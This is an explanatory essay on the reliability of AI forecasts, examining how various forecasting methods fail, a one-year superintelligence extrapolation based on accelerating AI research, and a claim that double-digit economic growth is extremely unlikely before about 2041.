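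Splitting a claim into steps can also make it look too likely. A detailed story is persuasive if each step is plausible, and readers seldom multiply the probabilities. If twenty independent steps each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 12%. An early success can also make a later one less likely. If AI replaced millions of office workers within two years, governments would probably be more willing to restrict it. A forecast that needs both rapid replacement and no new restrictions is therefore less likely than the product of their separate chances.

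Listing alternative routes can be just as misleading. If five routes to superintelligence are independent and each has a 10% chance of working, there is a 41% chance that at least one works. If all five need the same breakthrough, that chance may be barely above 10%. A forecaster who splits a claim into parts should therefore also estimate the whole claim directly, and look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

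### What each kind of forecast is good for

AI forecasters use several methods that answer different questions, and Sarma and colleagues assess most of these methods. Language models wrote most of their review, and the researchers checked it and corrected errors, including invented citations. At least one slip remains, because the review defines the main question of the 2023 expert survey in two ways. The exact definition is in the survey itself, and the slip hardly affects the comparison of methods.

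| Method | What it can tell | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extension | How fast a measured ability has grown, and roughly where it will be in a year or two | When the trend will break, or how much real work the measure covers |
| Expert surveys | What specialists believe, how much they disagree and whether they are changing their minds | Whether specialists are good at forecasting AGI |
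| Prediction platforms | How a crowd of forecasters reacts to news within days | Whether a good record on short questions carries over to 2050 |
| Growth models | What follows from stated assumptions, and which of them matter most | How likely the assumptions are |
| Scenarios | How events could fit together, and what people would need to prepare for | How likely the events are |

Prediction platforms have some less obvious problems. They need a question that someone can settle, so they replace AGI with a list of specific tests. Sarma and colleagues point out that such a list is usually easier to satisfy than a broad definition, which probably makes the platforms' dates too early. On platforms where people bet money, a question about 2050 ties up that money for decades. Few people trade on such questions, so a rich investor with a stake in AI could move the price.

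Extending trends has a different weakness. Developers who know that the public judges them by a test can train their models for it, and scores then rise faster than the ability the test was supposed to measure. Several trends that agree are better evidence than one, as long as they come from different kinds of data.

Growth models and scenarios are most useful to people who don't treat them as predictions. Jones and Tonetti's model, for instance, shows how much depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. If an attack is plausible and would do great harm, planners prepare for it without first agreeing on its probability.

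Agreement between several forecasting methods is weaker evidence for a date when the methods draw on the same information. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. That probably overstates their independence, since the experts in the surveys and the volunteers on the platforms read about the same new models and see the same graphs. The review itself warns of a similar circularity among AI companies, where those that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts. Their spending and forecasts reinforce each other, but neither is evidence that the other is right.

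### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra's claim of 6 November 2026 is conditional on the acceleration at Anthropic compounding, so it is not a claim that superintelligence is likely by November 2027. The threshold for superintelligence also matters, because AI could far exceed people on tasks that a computer can mark and still fall short in other cognitive work.

The mechanism, recursive self-improvement, is clear, but the extrapolation relies on a single acceleration at one company, so there is very little earlier data to test it against. A new method can also raise the pace once without raising it again, as with the acceleration that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

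The main assumption is easy to vary. A stage here means two years of progress at Anthropic's old pace. The latest stage took 12 months, and the extrapolation assumes each new stage takes half as long as the last. Nobody knows how many more stages superintelligence requires, so the table gives the time needed for four and for ten.

| Time each stage takes, compared with the last | Increase in pace at each stage | Time for four more stages | Time for ten more stages |
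|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 11 months | 12 months |
| 70% | 43% | 21 months | 27 months |
| 90% | 11% | 3.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 100% | none | 4 years | 10 years |

The distance to superintelligence hardly matters if the pace keeps doubling, but it matters a great deal if the pace rises by 11% at each stage, in which case the wait is three to six years.

The compounding is therefore the weakest step in Cotra's extrapolation. On her simplest assumptions, each doubling of the pace would take around five times as much research labour. She cites staff reports of large productivity gains, but such reports are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey about how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's wording and earlier research showing that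 people answer such questions badly.

Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is out of date as a measure of AI, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed.

The pace over the next few months would be much better evidence. If the acceleration compounds as the extrapolation assumes, Anthropic should make another two years of progress by about April 2027, moving four times as fast as it did before October 2025. If it is still moving only twice as fast by the middle of 2027, the one-year extrapolation will have failed, though progress will still be unusually quick.

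Outside researchers can test part of this once Anthropic releases three models that, according to The Indian Express, it finished training between July and October 2026. These models matter because, as thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

The most direct evidence would be a record of which improvements AI made without people. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If AI begins to make them and progress speeds up as a result, the case for compounding will be much stronger. More automation without faster progress would count against it, because researchers may need the extra help just to maintain the current pace as ideas become harder to find.

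### No double-digit growth for 10 to 15 years?

Moll and Imas say that growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. The claim includes a quantity, a threshold and a rough date, but not a numerical probability. Moll's bet doesn't provide one, because it has a different threshold and end date.

A checkable version of the claim would be that there is a less than 5% chance that output per person in the United States grows more than 10% in any year up to 2041. The claim has to name a country because accounting changes can push an advanced economy's reported growth past 10%. Ireland, an advanced economy, reported growth of about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper.

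The record only partly supports Moll and Imas. The American economy grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, when the government mobilised idle workers and factories for war, but its annual growth has not reached 10% in any of the 75 years to 2025. Under Laplace's rule, those 75 years imply a 16% chance of growth reaching 10% in at least one of the next 15. Davidson's correction, with a starting chance of 1 in 100, lowers this to 8%. History alone therefore makes such growth unlikely but not extremely unlikely, so the rest of Moll and Imas's case must come from the mechanism.

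Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold, from rapid automation throughout the economy to an absence of very destructive cyber incidents. Needing five assumptions doesn't by itself make such growth unlikely. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of double-digit growth would still be 33%. For that chance to fall below 5%, five equally likely assumptions would each need a chance below 55%. Some assumptions also make others more likely, since companies that can automate everything cheaply have a strong reason to invest. A short burst of growth may not need all five.

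The claim is strong for the early 2030s but noticeably weaker for 2041. It depends mainly on the doubt that automation will be fast, and its weakest step is extending that doubt to the whole 15 years. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, so their argument requires companies to stay slow to automate even when AI is far better than it is now. Electricity is a good precedent for slowness, because American factories became much more productive only two to four decades after they began to adopt it, as Sarma and colleagues note. But factory owners had to work out for themselves how to reorganise production around electric motors, whereas very capable AI might do much of the reorganising.

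Moll and Imas also suggest that people in the AI industry may expect faster growth because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy, or because they find the mathematics of growth theory seductive. This may well be true of some of them, but it isn't evidence about growth. An economist at a university that is slow to adopt new software could also extrapolate from their surroundings and expect too little growth.

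The best evidence on the speed of automation would be the delay between realistic trials showing that AI can do a whole job and most large employers using it for that job. If the delay were only a year or two in several big occupations, including physical ones that need robots, the claim would lose its main support. The number of people who use AI is a much poorer guide. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a person can try a chatbot without changing how a company works.

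Sarma and colleagues expect this dispute to be hard to settle step by step, because weak economic effects today fit both lasting slowness and the early years of a boom. Growth figures will become informative once they leave their usual range. American growth of 4 or 5% in the early 2030s would match the baseline Moll and Imas suggest. Growth of 7% and rising, if it weren't a rebound from a recession, would be strong evidence that they underestimated how quickly companies can change.
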